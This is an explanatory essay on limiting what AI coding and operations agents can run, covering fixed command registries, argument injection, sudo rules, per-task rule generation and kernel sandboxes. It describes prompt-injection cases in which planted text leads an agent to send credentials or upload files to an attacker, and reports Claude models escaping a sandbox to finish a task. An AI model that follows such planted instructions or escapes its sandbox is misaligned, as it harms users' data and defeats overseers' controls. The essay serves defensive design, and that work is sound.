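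Each entry on this list, or registry, holds a frozen argument vector, which is a program's absolute path and every argument the program will receive. An absolute path starts from the top of the file system, so the harness doesn't have to search the folders in `PATH` for the program.

### From an identifier to a running program

Suppose Ana's shop is online and she wants an agent to look after its servers at night. One entry in her registry prints the last 200 lines of a log:

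```
Identifier:  orders-log
Program:     /usr/bin/tail
Arguments:   ["tail", "-n", "200", "/var/log/shop/orders.log"]
```

1. Ana writes the entry, tests it, and stores the registry where the agent can't edit it.
2. The harness gives the model the identifiers, with a short description of each.
3. The model replies with an identifier, `orders-log`.
4. The harness looks for an entry with exactly that name. If there is none, it refuses the request and doesn't guess at the nearest match.
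5. The harness passes the stored path and arguments to the operating system through a call such as `execve`. No shell takes part, so a star or a dollar sign in an argument would reach the program unchanged.
6. The harness returns the output to the model.

If the model replied with a whole shell command, the harness would find no entry of that name and would refuse.

MITRE's *CWE-78*, the catalogue entry for software that builds operating-system commands from untrusted input, recommends both parts of this design. It advises developers to replace any function that passes a single string to a shell with one that takes separate arguments. Where they know all the acceptable values, it advises them to map fixed inputs, such as numeric IDs, to those values and reject everything else.

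MITRE also describes a version of the weakness in which an application lets its input choose the entire command and passes it straight to the operating system. This is a mistake in an ordinary application, but an agent's shell tool is designed to work this way. The developer has decided to trust the model to choose commands, and the tool has the same weakness whenever planted text can influence that choice.

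Looser rules leave more of the command to the model. A text pattern that permits some `tail` commands checks the command string, which the shell may parse differently from the gate. A prefix rule like Codex's compares argument vectors but fixes only their first elements, so a rule for `tail -n 200` would let the agent print the end of any file it can read. Some allowlists fix even less. Pydantic, which publishes a toolkit for building agents, warns in its documentation that its allowlist checks only the first word of a command, and that permitted programs such as `python`, `git` and `make` can start any other program.

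### Counting what a registry permits

Ana's registry has 12 frozen entries. Four print the logs of the shop's four services, three report on disk space, memory and uptime, and three check the backups, the security certificate and the payment connection. One starts a backup and one runs the tests. Each entry permits one invocation, so together they permit exactly 12.

She then adds a template for restarting a service:

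```
Identifier:  restart
Program:     /opt/shop/bin/restart-service
Arguments:   ["restart-service", ENVIRONMENT, SERVICE]
ENVIRONMENT: test, staging, live
SERVICE:     web, orders, mail, search
```

The two variable parts are slots. With three environments and four services, the template permits 3 × 4 = 12 invocations, and the whole registry permits 24. Ana can print all 24, read them, and try each one on a spare machine. She might notice that restarting the live `orders` service would interrupt customers who are paying, and remove that combination. MITRE's *CWE-88* recommends checking values after combining them, because values that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together.

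Each new slot multiplies the template's number of possible invocations by the number of values it allows. A third slot with ten values would raise the template's total from 12 to 120 and the registry's from 24 to 132. Reading all 132 would be tedious but still possible.

A slot for free text is different. Suppose Ana wants the agent to look up orders in the log, and adds a template for `grep`, which prints the lines of a file that contain a given text:

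`["grep", "-F", TEXT, "/var/log/shop/orders.log"]`

The option `-F` makes `grep` take the text literally. If `TEXT` can be anything up to 20 characters long, drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, the number of possible values is

1 + 95 + 95² + … + 95²⁰ ≈ 3.6 × 10³⁹.

Ana can no longer read the list. She has to reason about what any value at all could do.

Because no shell parses the text, it can't start a second command. A space can't split it into two arguments either, because each string in the vector stays whole. But the program may still treat the text as an option. MITRE calls this weakness argument injection, and *CWE-88* illustrates it with a program that lists one file by name. The program checks that the name contains only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. A name that starts with a hyphen passes the check, but `ls` treats it as an option and can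 then list a whole folder and everything below it.

MITRE suggests two simple fixes. The developer can require the name to start with a letter or digit, or put `--` before it to mark the end of the options. In Ana's template, `--` would go just before `TEXT`. Some programs don't recognise it (`echo`, for example, just prints it), so she has to test each one.

A typed slot is stricter. If the agent only needs to look up order numbers, the harness can convert the model's text to a whole number, check that it is between 1 and 99,999, and write out the digits itself.

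| What the slot accepts | Possible argument vectors | Can the value act as an option? |
|---|---|---|
| One of four listed words | 4 | no |
| A whole number from 1 to 99,999 | 99,999 | no |
| Up to 20 characters, after `--` | about 3.6 × 10³⁹ | no, if the program recognises the marker |
| Up to 20 characters, without `--` | about 3.6 × 10³⁹ | yes |

Nobody would read 99,999 entries, but Ana can describe them in one sentence and be sure that none contains a hyphen, a slash or a space. She can't be as sure what `grep` would print for each one. The number 1 appears in most lines of a log, so a search for it would print most of the file, including customers' names. An empty search term would print the whole file. *CWE-78* gives a simpler example: "boat" contains only letters, but it isn't valid input if a program expects a colour. Ana would do better to write a small program that takes an order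 number and prints that order, and to register that program instead of `grep`.

### Lessons from `sudo`

System administrators have kept registries like this for decades. A file called *sudoers* lists the commands that a user may run with an administrator's rights through `sudo`. The file's manual, which Arch Linux publishes online, gives several examples of rules that permit more than their author intended.

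If a rule names a program but lists no arguments, the user may add any arguments. To forbid them, the administrator has to write an empty pair of quotation marks. A registry for an agent should instead treat a missing argument list as an error, so that an omission doesn't grant the broadest permission.

Wildcards in `sudo` rules can allow more than intended. `sudo` joins all the arguments into one string before comparing them with the rule, so a star can match spaces and whatever follows them. In the manual's example, a rule that lets operators print system logs whose names share a common beginning also lets them add the name of a second, unrelated file. The manual recommends using a regular expression, a more exact kind of pattern, to rule out spaces. For anything complicated, it suggests checking the arguments in a separate script. A command with its program and arguments fixed in advance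 avoids the problem because the user supplies no arguments to compare.

The manual warns against allowing all commands and then excluding some, because a user can copy a forbidden program to a new name and run the copy. O'Reilly's *Restricting root’s Abilities via sudo* is a recipe for administrators who want to permit everything except a few commands, and its solution is "Don't." It advises them to list each acceptable command and make sure that none of them can open a shell.

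*sudoers* adds to what a user can already do, so a user who is denied `sudo` still has their ordinary rights. Ana's registry, by contrast, has to replace the agent's shell tool, because an agent that kept an unrestricted shell could use it to run commands that aren't in the registry.

### The exact guarantee

Every program the harness starts, together with its complete argument list, is one of the 24 on Ana's list, as long as the agent has no other way to start programs, the agent can't edit the registry, and the harness looks up entries correctly.

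This guarantee is stronger than any a filter provides, because it holds for any model, any planted instruction and any number of attempts. If a filter misses a quarter of dangerous commands, an agent with five tries will probably get one through. With the registry, even five thousand tries can't produce an invocation other than the 24 it allows.

The guarantee doesn't cover which command the model chooses. If Ana asks for a restart of the test service and the model picks `live`, the harness will restart the live one. It also doesn't cover the order or number of requests. Five requests in a row can form 24⁵ different sequences, or almost eight million, which Ana hasn't reviewed. An agent that restarted the live `web` service every minute would keep the shop offline using only an approved command. Ana could add a limit, such as one restart an hour.

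Planted text can influence the choice as well. The orders log may contain notes that customers wrote, and a stranger could put instructions in one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the action-selector pattern, which prevents this. The model turns a request into one or more predefined tool calls, like a "switch" statement in a program, and never receives the results. Text in the results therefore can't affect it, although text in the original request still can. The pattern suits a customer-service chatbot that picks from a fixed set of actions. Ana's agent couldn't use it, because the agent has to read the logs to find out which service needs a restart. A planted instruction can therefore affect which of the 24 invocations the agent picks, but can't add to them.

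The largest gap is that the guarantee covers only how a program starts. The *sudoers* manual states that once `sudo` runs a program, "that program is free to do whatever it pleases".

### Fixing the program's surroundings

Ana's entry for running the tests holds the path `/usr/bin/npm` and the arguments `["npm", "test"]`. These never change, but what `npm test` runs depends on the project's files, which the agent may be able to edit. `npm` also normally runs the project's test command through a shell, so *no shell* means only that the harness doesn't use one.

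The source file *shell_risk.rs* classifies `npm test`, along with the test and build commands of two other languages, as writing only to known places inside the project. That is a fair description of most projects, but the command doesn't guarantee it, because a test can write anywhere the user running it can. Only that harness's sandbox makes the label safe to rely on.

To fix what a program does, an administrator has to fix everything it depends on.

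| What the program depends on | How it can change the result | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Program file | Someone replaces the file at the stored path | Store a digest of the file and check it before each start |
| Libraries | The program loads shared code that someone has updated | Keep programs and libraries in a read-only disk image |
| Environment variables | A variable points to other settings or libraries | Start with a minimal environment and add only named variables |
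| Working directory | A relative path leads to a different file | Store the directory in the entry |
| Configuration | A settings file names another program to run | Supply a settings file that the agent can't edit |
| Input files | Their contents change what the program does or prints | Use a read-only copy |

`sudo` can check the program file against a stored digest. In an example from Arch Linux's copy of the manual, operators can write to the folder that holds a backup script. If one of them edits the script, the digest no longer matches and `sudo` refuses to run it. According to the manual, anyone who can write to the file may be able to replace it after the check and before the program starts. Ana can avoid this by keeping registered programs where the agent can't write.

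A registry should store each program's path as well as its digest. In the sudo-users mailing list thread *Grant permission by "digest" only?* (2020), a user asked to permit any file with a given digest, wherever it was stored, and Miller, who maintains `sudo`, added the feature. It is convenient when programs move between folders, but some programs behave differently depending on the name under which they start. A digest also covers only one file. On most Linux systems, `npm` is a script that finds its interpreter by searching `PATH`, so Ana could check the digest of `npm` every time and still run it with the wrong interpreter.

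`PATH` is one of many environment variables that can be dangerous. By default, `sudo` starts each command with a new, minimal environment, and its manual encourages administrators to keep that default because nobody can list every dangerous variable. The same argument applies to blocklists of commands. Agent harnesses don't always start commands with a minimal environment. In Pydantic's toolkit, a command inherits the agent's whole environment, which may include access keys for paid services, unless the developer changes the setting.

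Before `sudo` starts, most operating systems also discard environment variables that could change which libraries a program loads, because `sudo` runs with special rights. A harness usually has no special rights, so it must remove those variables itself.

All this is feasible for `tail` and a log file. The program and its libraries seldom change, it needs hardly any environment, and Ana expects the log to grow. She could fix everything in advance for `npm test` except the project, which the agent is there to change.

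`sudo` has two features for controlling programs that start other programs. One stops a program from starting any others, which would make `npm test` useless because it has to start the tests. The other checks each new program against the rules. That would limit which programs the tests could start, but a program already running could still read and write files. The manual states this limit for shells, and a test written in JavaScript can also read and write files without starting another program.

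### Rules that a model writes for each task

A registry takes time to write, and a general one gives each task more permissions than it needs. An agent investigating slow email, for example, doesn't need permission to restart the search service. In *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own model writes a set of rules for each task.

The model sees the user's request and, before calling any tool, proposes rules that allow the websites, files and commands the task requires. The user can edit these rules before confirming them. The harness checks every later request against the confirmed rules and prompts the user about any request the rules don't cover. The organisation can also set base rules that no task can override, such as a ban on reading stored credentials.

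The best part of the design is that the model writes the rules before it reads anything from outside, so a hidden instruction on a web page can't influence them. In one worked example, a user asks for a summary of three blog posts. The confirmed rules allow the agent to fetch pages from the blog and write to a reports folder, but not to run shell commands. The third post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to a stranger. The model follows the instruction, but the harness blocks the attempt because the task's rules forbid shell commands and the base rules separately forbid reading the key.

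These rules are patterns, though, and share the weaknesses of other patterns. A rule that allows a folder or a family of commands can cover far more invocations than anyone could list, and someone still has to vouch for the rule.

The model can't do this alone, because a model that misjudges commands is likely to misjudge rules too. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this when they tested malicious add-ons from a public collection. ClawGuard raised the share of data-theft attempts that failed from 41% to only 67% with the weakest of five models, while the share reached 94% with the strongest. They attribute the thefts that still succeeded mainly to weaker models, whose imprecise rules and inspections let some malicious behaviour pass as part of the task.

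The user's confirmation replaces many small decisions with one made before the work starts, which should help with fatigue. But a mistake in that decision applies to the whole task, and people who approve nearly half of an agent's overreaching requests may not notice an overly broad rule. The security tests don't settle this, because Zhao and colleagues automatically refused every approval request instead of asking people. The organisation vouches only for the base rules, which are a blocklist and cover only what somebody thought of.

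It would be safer for the model to choose each task's permissions from a list that an administrator has already reviewed. For the slow email, it might select the mail log, the memory report and a restart of the `mail` service in the test environment, and Ana would confirm those three. If the model selected too much and she didn't notice, the agent would still be limited to the 24 invocations she had tested.

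### Agents that compose new commands

One objection is that a registry removes what makes agents useful. A shell lets an agent combine small programs into a command that nobody has written before, such as one that counts yesterday's failed payments by country. If Ana had foreseen every command the agent would need, she could have written an ordinary script instead of using a language model.

The last point is too strong. Ana's agent would still read the logs, work out what has gone wrong and decide which service to restart, and an ordinary script does that badly. Choosing well among 24 actions can be hard even if each action is simple. But the agent could not handle a problem that needs a 25th action. It could only stop and wake Ana, or leave the problem until morning.

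ClawGuard provides some evidence on how much of an agent's work people and models can foresee. Zhao and colleagues gave agents ordinary tasks and compared their success with and without the rules. The table shows what share of their original success rate the agents kept under the rules, averaged over five models.

| Tasks | With every approval request refused | With up to three approvals per task |
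|---|---|---|
| 300 software problems reported on GitHub | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| 166 jobs in an operating system | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| 812 tasks on websites | 78.5% | 91.7% |

Rules written before the work began were enough for most of it, even in programming. When every request was refused, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6% of its success rate and GPT-5.4 lost 8.1%. Weaker models lost more, probably because they wrote less precise rules. These results are evidence against the idea that an agent must be free to run anything. They don't show that a registry of frozen argument vectors would do as well, because a single pattern can permit commands nobody has thought of yet.

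Frozen entries fit programming poorly, even for harmless actions. Suppose a project has 500 files of 200 lines each, and the agent wants to print part of one. A file of 200 lines contains 200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100 stretches of consecutive lines, so the project has about ten million, each needing its own entry. A tool with typed slots for a file inside the project and two line numbers covers them all, and most harnesses already have something like it. Such tools can handle much of the reading and editing an agent would otherwise do through a shell.

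A registry of fixed commands can include `npm test`, but the code that command runs differs each time. The guarantee is therefore weakest for running new code, which is the step that matters most.

In operations work, by contrast, the programs are finished, other people maintain them, and the agent has no reason to edit them. The same few actions recur every night. Fixing the arguments therefore determines most of what happens, as long as Ana also fixes the environment the programs run in and prevents the agent from modifying the registered programs.

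How soon an entry saves time also depends on how often its command runs. If Ana needs ten minutes to write and test an entry, and would otherwise spend about 33 seconds reviewing each request, the entry saves time from its 19th use. The entry for the orders log might reach that on its first night. A command that counts failed payments by country might never run again, in which case sending it to a reviewer would be quicker.

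The two methods combine well for this reason. The harness can run registered entries at once and refer anything else to Ana when she is at her desk, or refuse it when she is asleep. If the same refused request keeps appearing in the morning's record, she can take the time to read the program's manual and try it on a spare machine, then add an entry for it. Each new entry makes the registry more permissive, so she should also remove entries that the agent no longer uses.

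## The case for confining effects instead of judging text

A registry can keep the command `npm test` from changing, but not the code that the tests run, because the agent's job is to change that code. Confinement limits what the code can affect. The operating system restricts which files a command may change and which computers it may contact, and applies the same limits to every program the command starts. Ana can set these limits without working out what the tests will do.

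### Analysis, confinement and preview

A semantic safeguard deals with what a command does instead of how it is written. Three methods do this. Analysis works out the command's effects before the command runs. Confinement restricts those effects while the command runs. Preview runs the command on a disposable copy of the files and shows the changes to a reviewer, who accepts or discards them.

| Method | What it can guarantee | What the guarantee depends on |
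|---|---|---|
| Analysis | A command that the analyser has proved harmless won't cause the effect | The real shell, programs and files match the analyser's model |
| Confinement | No process in the sandbox will complete a forbidden step | The sandbox checks every way of taking that step |
| Preview | The real files stay as they are until the reviewer accepts the changes | The copy also blocks effects that nobody can discard, such as sending a message |

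Only confinement guarantees limits on the effects of every command, including commands that nobody can analyse. But it does not ensure that the permitted steps are sensible.

### One write inside the folder and one outside

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or contact another computer. Each request it makes to the kernel is called a system call. A sandbox limits which system calls the kernel will allow from a process and from any processes it starts.

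Suppose Ana's agent runs `npm test` in `/home/ana/shop`, and the sandbox permits writing only in that folder. One of the tests saves its results.

1. `npm` starts a shell, and the shell starts the test program. Each inherits the limits of the sandbox.
2. The test program asks the kernel to open `/home/ana/shop/results.txt` for writing.
3. The kernel follows the path, finds that the file lies in the permitted folder, and opens it.
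4. The program writes the results.

Another test has a bug and tries to write to `/home/ana/notes/apples.txt`. At step 3, the kernel finds that the file is outside the permitted folder and returns an error. The test may report the error, crash or try again, but Ana's notes stay unchanged. Deleting or renaming the file would take a different system call, which the kernel also checks.

In a sandbox, the wording of a command doesn't matter, because the shell replaces any variables and wildcards before the kernel receives the path. A text editor, a backup program and a short script all have to go through the kernel to change a file, so the sandbox doesn't need a list of them. A redirection never appears in the argument vector, but the sandbox still covers it because the shell that makes the request is also inside the sandbox.

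Network limits need an extra component because people write rules about domain names, but the kernel handles IP addresses. A sandbox can block direct connections and leave only a route to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved domains.

### Stopping a step without predicting the run

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every command, but the kernel can still keep every command from writing to Ana's notes, because it doesn't need to predict what a command will do. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a rule that a program must never write to the part of a disk from which the computer starts. A monitor that watches the program as it runs can enforce this rule by stepping in when the program is about to write there.

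A sandbox can run the command that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and deletes Ana's notes if it finds one. Nobody has to prove the conjecture first, because the kernel would block any attempt to delete the notes.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. Treat a run as a sequence of steps, let *S* be the set of all runs a program could produce, and let *p* be a test that a single run passes or fails. The rule must then meet three conditions:

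1. The program obeys the rule exactly when every run in *S* passes *p*.
2. Once a run has failed *p*, no later step can make it pass.
3. A run that fails *p* already fails after some finite number of steps.

In computer science, a safety property is a rule that some particular bad thing never happens. "Never write outside the folder" is a safety property because each run can be judged on its own, a violation happens at a definite step, and no later step undoes it.

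"Nothing the agent publishes depends on Ana's password" fails the first condition, because checking it requires comparing runs with different passwords, and a monitor sees only one run. "The tests eventually finish" fails the third. Tests that are still running could always finish later, so a sandbox can't guarantee that the agent does its job.

A monitor can still prevent some disclosures by enforcing a stricter rule. In Schneider's example, a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states: it allows everything until the program reads a file, then refuses every attempt to send. This rule prevents any file's contents from leaving by message, but it also prevents an agent that has read a project's instructions from downloading the library they mention.

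In addition to the three conditions, the monitor has to be able to act in time. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to a program and can't take it back. If the program promises to stop using the resource and then uses it again, the service may already have lent it to someone else by the time the monitor detects this. Similarly, stopping a program after it leaks a password doesn't undo the leak. The monitor has to refuse the connection, often without information about whether the data matters.

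Hamlen and colleagues also point out that a monitor may stop a program halfway, and someone may then have to undo the completed part, whereas an analyser finds a violation before the program runs. If a script deletes the old build and then fails because it can't write the new one outside the folder, Ana is left without a build.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes Claude Code's optional sandbox for shell commands. The sandbox uses Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, and the program bubblewrap on Linux. Its limits cover each command and all its child processes.

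| Effect | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Writing files | Only in the working folder and the folders inside it |
| Reading files | Almost the whole computer, including stored credentials |
| Contacting other computers | No domain until the user approves it |

In auto-allow mode, a command that can run inside these limits runs without a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. If Ana had 80 prompts a day, the same reduction would leave her with about 13.

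The figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, and the company gives no details of how it measured the reduction. Another developer's reduction would depend on how much of the work stays in one folder. The figure also covers only permission prompts, so it doesn't show whether accidents fell. Still, unlike a broad allow rule, the sandbox removes prompts while limiting the damage a command can do.

Anthropic stresses that the file and network limits depend on each other. If a hijacked agent has unrestricted network access, it can send out any secret it can read. If it can write anywhere, it can alter other software to regain network access. The default settings rely heavily on the network limit because a sandboxed command can read login keys. Users can prevent this by blocking reads of the home directory and then allowing reads of the project.

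Such limits matter even if a careful judge reviews each command. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also asked it to send stored credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a check on whether the agent was following the user's wishes would find no violation. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and the network work in such a case. With the sandbox's default settings, only the network limit would have been an obstacle.

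Schneider also requires that the program cannot alter the monitor and that the monitor sees every relevant step. Claude Code meets the first requirement by blocking all writes by sandboxed commands to its own settings files. When a project shares its Git store with another folder, the sandbox lets commands update that store but protects the files that can make Git run other programs.

Seeing every step is harder. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and a rule against sending has to cover them all. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but permission rules govern the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files. Commands also inherit the environment variables of the process that starts them, which may include credentials that file rules don't protect. If the user permits a connection to a powerful service on the same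 machine, a command can use that service to act outside the sandbox.

The sandbox also has to be running. According to Anthropic, if a required component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without confinement. An organisation that depends on the sandbox should change this setting so that Claude Code refuses to start.

### Computing effects and previewing them

Confinement doesn't show Ana what a command will do within the permitted folder, but analysis might. The first obstacle to analysis is the shell itself, and Greenberg and Blatt (2019) removed much of that obstacle in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*. They wrote Smoosh, a working shell in which every step follows a precise mathematical definition. On three test suites, Smoosh followed the POSIX standard more closely than the seven other shells they tried, and the work exposed bugs in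 several of those shells and in the standard.

Smoosh can run a script with real system calls or with simulated ones, which let a user step through a line and watch each variable, star and command substitution expand without changing a real file. This could help with a command such as `rm -r "$BUILD_DIR"`, where the danger depends on what the variable expands to. Greenberg and Blatt mention a script for the game platform Steam that wiped people's hard drives because its author had misunderstood expansion.

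Greenberg and Blatt also explain why the shell is harder to model than most languages. Programs in other languages usually reach the kernel through a library, but system calls are part of the meaning of the shell language itself. Starting a program, connecting two programs and opening a file all depend on the operating system, so a faithful model may have to include more and more of it. The shell standard also leaves some behaviour open. Greenberg and Blatt count 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined", so two correct shells may treat the same line differently. A gate that relied on Smoosh would be safe only if the real shell made the same choices as Smoosh.

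Smoosh also defines only the shell's behaviour. For `npm test`, it can show that the shell will start `npm` with the argument `test`, but not what the tests will do. An analyser would still need a specification of every program involved, like those that Caruca produces.

Preview avoids this by running the real programs. One tool, `try`, makes a command's writes to the file system temporary, so the user can inspect the changes before they reach the real files. If Ana's agent runs `rm -r "$BUILD_DIR"` in `try`, she can see which folder the command deleted while the real folder is still intact. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses `try` for shell commands and compares the temporary writes with a policy when the command ends.

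If `try` applies the recorded changes, Ana gets the changes she saw. If the harness instead runs the command again on the real files, the result can differ because the time, the network or another file may have changed. If Ana keeps working in the folder before `try` applies the recorded changes, her edits can conflict with them.

Preview works for files because a command can change a disposable copy, but an email sent to a customer can't be taken back. The original `try` can only allow all network access or none, so a command that needs the network either fails in the preview or has real effects outside it. Adam and colleagues added a proxy to limit the preview to chosen domains, but requests to those domains still reach real services. A preview therefore also needs confinement to limit what a command can do outside it.

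### What a correct boundary still lets through

The permitted folder may contain the files that Ana most wants to keep. Her project holds a month of notes that she never saved in Git, and the agent is allowed to write anywhere in the project. A sweeping deletion there, like the one that destroyed a user's untracked files, would break no rule. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folder the user selects, but a hijacked Claude could still damage that folder.

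Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without deletion. The last option would keep Ana's notes from being deleted, but a program that can write to a file can usually replace everything in it. Making the notes read-only is safer, if she remembers where all of them are.

A permitted network destination can also receive secrets. Anthropic describes an incident in which hidden instructions in a file led an agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on a service on the approved list. The agent needed access to that service, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic responded by allowing only requests that carried the session's own credentials, and it now thinks of approving a domain as granting access to everything the service offers.

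The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox allows or blocks connections based on the domain name a program supplies, and doesn't read encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that a program may sometimes reach a destination outside the allowed list. Organisations that need a firmer limit can install a proxy that inspects the traffic, but that proxy can read everything the commands send, so they also have to protect it.

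Rules about paths have a different weakness, because more than one path can lead to the same file. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location, so a link inside the project can lead to a file outside it. Anthropic notes that a sandbox has to follow the link before it compares the path with the rules. That doesn't help with a hard link, which gives one file two equal names. If Ana once gave `apples.txt` a second name inside the project, a write through that name also changes the file in her notes folder, even though the kernel checked a permitted path.

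If Ana forbids reading `/home/ana/keys.txt` but has already copied its contents into the project, the rule protects the original but not the copy.

Some useful work can't be done inside a sandbox. Deploying the shop means changing a live server, which is the kind of effect a sandbox is meant to prevent. Other tools fail for technical reasons, such as Docker, a widely used program for running containers, which doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox at all. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it again outside. The user has to approve, and that approval has all the weaknesses of human review. An administrator can turn off these retries. Administrators can also list programs that run outside the sandbox, but they can't stop developers from adding more programs to the list.

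In Cowork's first version, the agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside it could make an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main program out because a failure in the virtual machine left the agent unable to respond to users. The code that the agent writes still runs inside.

The boundary can also be faulty. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. It also reports that in its products, the established isolation software held, while parts the company had built itself failed. The kernel's guarantee therefore depends on how well the software and settings implement it.

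### Harm from permitted steps

Steps that are each acceptable can be unacceptable in combination. Adam and colleagues at Brown University observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a settings file from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The settings file contains a private key for a paid service. Copying a file inside the permitted area and publishing a project are each acceptable, but together they publish the key.

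A fixed sandbox can't distinguish this case from a harmless one in which the file only turns on more detailed error messages. It could block all network access, but then the developer couldn't publish anything and would probably turn the sandbox off. Schneider's two-state monitor has the same problem, because it would block publishing after any file had been read.

Adam and colleagues propose a separate policy for each request. They analyse a tool's code in advance to list the kinds of effects it can have, such as writing files or contacting the network. Developers then wrap each of those operations in its own small sandbox, and the analysis confirms that they haven't missed any. When the agent uses the tool, the harness supplies limits that fit the situation. Once a sensitive key is in the project, for example, the harness can hide the key's file from Git and still let the rest of the project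 be published.

They compared this design with simpler ones in three scenarios. One was the published key. In another, a tool secretly sent usage data over the network while a developer worked on private code. In the third, the agent had to save a key in the project and change a start-up file in the home directory, but might put the key in the wrong place. Each scenario had one version the user would want and one the user wouldn't.

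| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis with a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox gave the right result in three of six cases, no better than having no protection. The researchers chose scenarios in which the right limit changes with the situation, so this result doesn't show that fixed sandboxes are useless. The perfect score also calls for some caution, because six replayed sessions are very few and the experiment assumed that each request already came with the correct policy. In real use, a person or a model would have to notice that the settings file contained a key and write the rule, and either could make a mistake.

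### Why permitted effects still need checks

Some defenders of confinement argue that it makes command checks unnecessary. If the kernel enforces the limits however a command is written, a blocklist or a reviewer seems to add only delay. This argument holds for effects that the limits forbid. For example, if no command can write to `/home/ana/notes`, a rule against commands that mention that path adds little.

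Confining effects doesn't prevent mistakes that fall within the limits. `rm -r build` and `rm -r drafts` make the same kinds of system call in the same folder, but the first removes files that the agent can recreate in a minute, and the second may remove a month of writing. The kernel can't distinguish the deletion Ana wanted from one she didn't, because the difference lies in her request and in what the files mean to her. A reviewer who reads the command or a preview of the files to be deleted might notice the mistake.

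For this reason, Claude Code still applies its deny rules and its built-in check on deletions in auto-allow mode. The checks and the sandbox also fail in different ways. A check can wrongly approve a command because it looks harmless, but Anthropic notes that the sandbox still restricts an approved command that does more than its name suggests.

Ana could draw the boundary more tightly by making `drafts` read-only, so that no check is needed to protect it. This works whenever she can say in advance which files matter, and it is better than relying on a reviewer to notice a harmful command. But a coding agent has to change source files, and the permission that lets it make good edits also lets it make bad ones. For those files, frequent backups may protect her better than any decision made before the command runs, since they let her undo a mistake that nobody caught beforehand.

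Backups don't help with effects that the sandbox permits outside the machine. The agent that looks after Ana's live servers must be able to restart the `orders` service, so its sandbox has to allow that request. A restart at three in the morning may fix a fault, but the same system calls during a sale would interrupt customers who are paying.
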